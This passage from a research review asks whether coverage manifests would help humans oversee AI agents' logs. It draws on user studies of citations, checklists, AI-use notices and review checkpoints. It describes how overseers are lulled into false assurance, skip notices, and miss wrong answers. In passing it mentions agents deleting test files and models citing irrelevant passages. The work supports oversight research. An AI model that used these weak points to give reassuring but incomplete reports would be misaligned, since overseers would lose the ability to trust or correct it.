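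The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. Several accepted a wrong answer because evidence was present. One wrote that the display contained the information they would have used to make the decision themselves. Another complained that citations let people check only the sources the agent used, not the ones it missed. A third ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence.

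An overseer who has just confirmed four citations may likewise be less inclined to worry about the rest of the log.

The researchers hand-picked the linked screenshots to support important parts of each summary, so the comparison can't show whether irrelevant citations would reassure people just as much. That matters because models can cite a passage merely because it contains a matching name, and an overseer who never opens the link wouldn't notice.

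### Whether people would read a manifest

People may overlook even a prominent notice. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested notices about the use of AI in news articles. These notices are only an analogy for a manifest, because they disclosed that AI had helped produce an article, not how much source material it had read. The researchers recruited 40 people, put the notices at the top of the articles and told participants to read the notices first. Six people later mentioned that they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session. The researchers excluded them, so the results describe only the 34 who read the notices.

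An overseer with a long queue of answers has less reason to read a notice than someone in an experiment who has just been told to read it. Six participants thought people would probably skip the detailed notices, and some compared them to cookie banners that people accept without reading.

Forcing people to stop may not solve this. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for systematic literature reviews, which are supposed to find and assess all the relevant research on a question. The system pauses at certain points for the researcher to approve its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 survey respondents (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

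This was a stated attitude, not observed behaviour, and the survey had no comparison group using a version without checkpoints. We also cannot assume that the other 41 would have checked everything. Still, the result suggests that a required click on "I have read the coverage manifest" could easily become a formality.

People also seem to decide whether to check an answer by how hard the question feels. Lee and colleagues found that VizCopilot users were less likely to check answers to prompts that seemed simple, and that this impression was often wrong. "Did any agent delete a test file?" sounds simple and has a one-word answer, but answering it requires reading the whole log. An overseer might therefore neglect the manifest on the questions that most depend on it.

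Many participants wanted to control how much detail they saw. In the news experiment, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred the one-line notice. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice that readers could expand. Five of the 18 people in the stock study also wanted details of missing values only on request. A coverage sentence in the answer that readers could expand to see the full table would suit these preferences, but the preferences don't establish that people would make better decisions with that design.

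### Whether a manifest would lower trust in sound answers

Prajod and colleagues also measured the effect of the notices on trust. Everyone first read four articles without notices. In two later sessions, 16 of the 34 participants saw a one-line notice on each article and 18 saw a detailed one. The detailed notice described the AI's role in several stages of production, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, and could spend a token to reveal its source.

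| Measure | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The drop in trust was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles with a detailed notice. The fall in subscriptions was significant only when the detailed notice disclosed heavy use of AI. The one-line notice didn't reduce trust scores at all, which suggests that a short statement of coverage may not either.

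In interviews, 22 people mentioned interest in the topic as a reason for spending a token, 19 mentioned trust, and eight spent one because they had reached the last article. More source-checking therefore does not necessarily mean less trust. The session without notices always came first, so growing familiarity with the task might explain part of the increase.

A manifest could have a different effect from a notice that AI drafted an article, because it gives more relevant information. The notice doesn't identify anything wrong with the article, so a reader has little to go on except a general attitude to AI. A report that the tool skipped 30 unfinished runs gives an overseer a specific reason to doubt a "no", so some loss of trust would be correct. A manifest would do harm if it reported full coverage and still made an overseer trust a "no" less. None of these experiments tested this. If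 it happened, the overseer would probably waste time rereading logs, which is less serious than missing a deletion.

### Which prediction has the most support

False assurance has the most direct support, since it appeared when people judged real agents' work, and their confidence rose most where they were wrong. But that result comes from only twelve people and a checklist that repeated the agent's own mistakes. For a manifest, the greatest danger is probably a figure that makes coverage look nearly complete. Readers would react to "194 of 200 scans completed" as they would to a row of green ticks, even though the tool had read only 72% of the text.

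An overseer could also be reassured by a manifest without reading it. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, argues that readers may scroll past a detailed notice yet take its presence as a sign of openness, but acknowledges that studies have not tested this. If it is true, attaching a manifest that nobody opens could be worse than attaching none.

The evidence that seeing gaps improves people's judgement is weaker. Song and Szafir's crowdworkers noticed increasing amounts of missing data, and VizCopilot's users could see what the chatbot had left out. But the checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and the designs for missing values improved accuracy in only one of four chart experiments. The most plausible benefit is that overseers can use a list of failed calls to decide which transcripts to retry, without working out how far the failures should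 lower their confidence.

Small choices in presentation may decide which prediction comes true. In line graphs showing averages, Song and Szafir's participants rated data quality at 4.53 when the line passed through the estimated points and 3.85 when it didn't, although both designs had error bars. Developers should therefore be cautious about applying a result from one display to another. Overseers may respond differently to "the tool read 72% of the log" and "the tool did not read 28% of the log", even though the two statements are equivalent.

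### How far the findings apply to trained overseers

None of these participants were trained overseers doing their usual work. Song and Szafir paid crowdworkers a dollar for 87 charts. Most of the news readers were between 25 and 34, and all came from around one research institute. The employees who checked Magentic-UI are a closer match because they had some experience with agents, but they judged answers to everyday questions and had nothing at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies this as a wider weakness of the field, where most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and much of the remaining work is conceptual.

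Training could make a manifest more useful. An overseer who understands why covering 97% of scans can mean covering only 72% of tokens is less likely to accept the higher figure. Professionals may also have the authority to rerun a query or refuse to sign off on it, so they can act on what they learn from the manifest. Someone investigating a suspected incident has more reason to look at it.

Many of the participants who checked Magentic-UI's answers repeated the task themselves in a browser, which the researchers think may have reduced the difference between the two displays' results. An overseer can't do that with a store of 60 million tokens, because reading it would take about 3,000 hours. People missed 11 of 24 wrong answers when they could look up the facts, so overseers who can't may well miss more.

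Most of these studies lasted about an hour, and every display was new to the participants. An overseer might see dozens of manifests a day, most of them similar and few leading to a discovery. With that much repetition, they might learn to recognise unusual gaps quickly, or they might stop looking. An hour-long experiment can't show which would happen, even if its participants are trained overseers.
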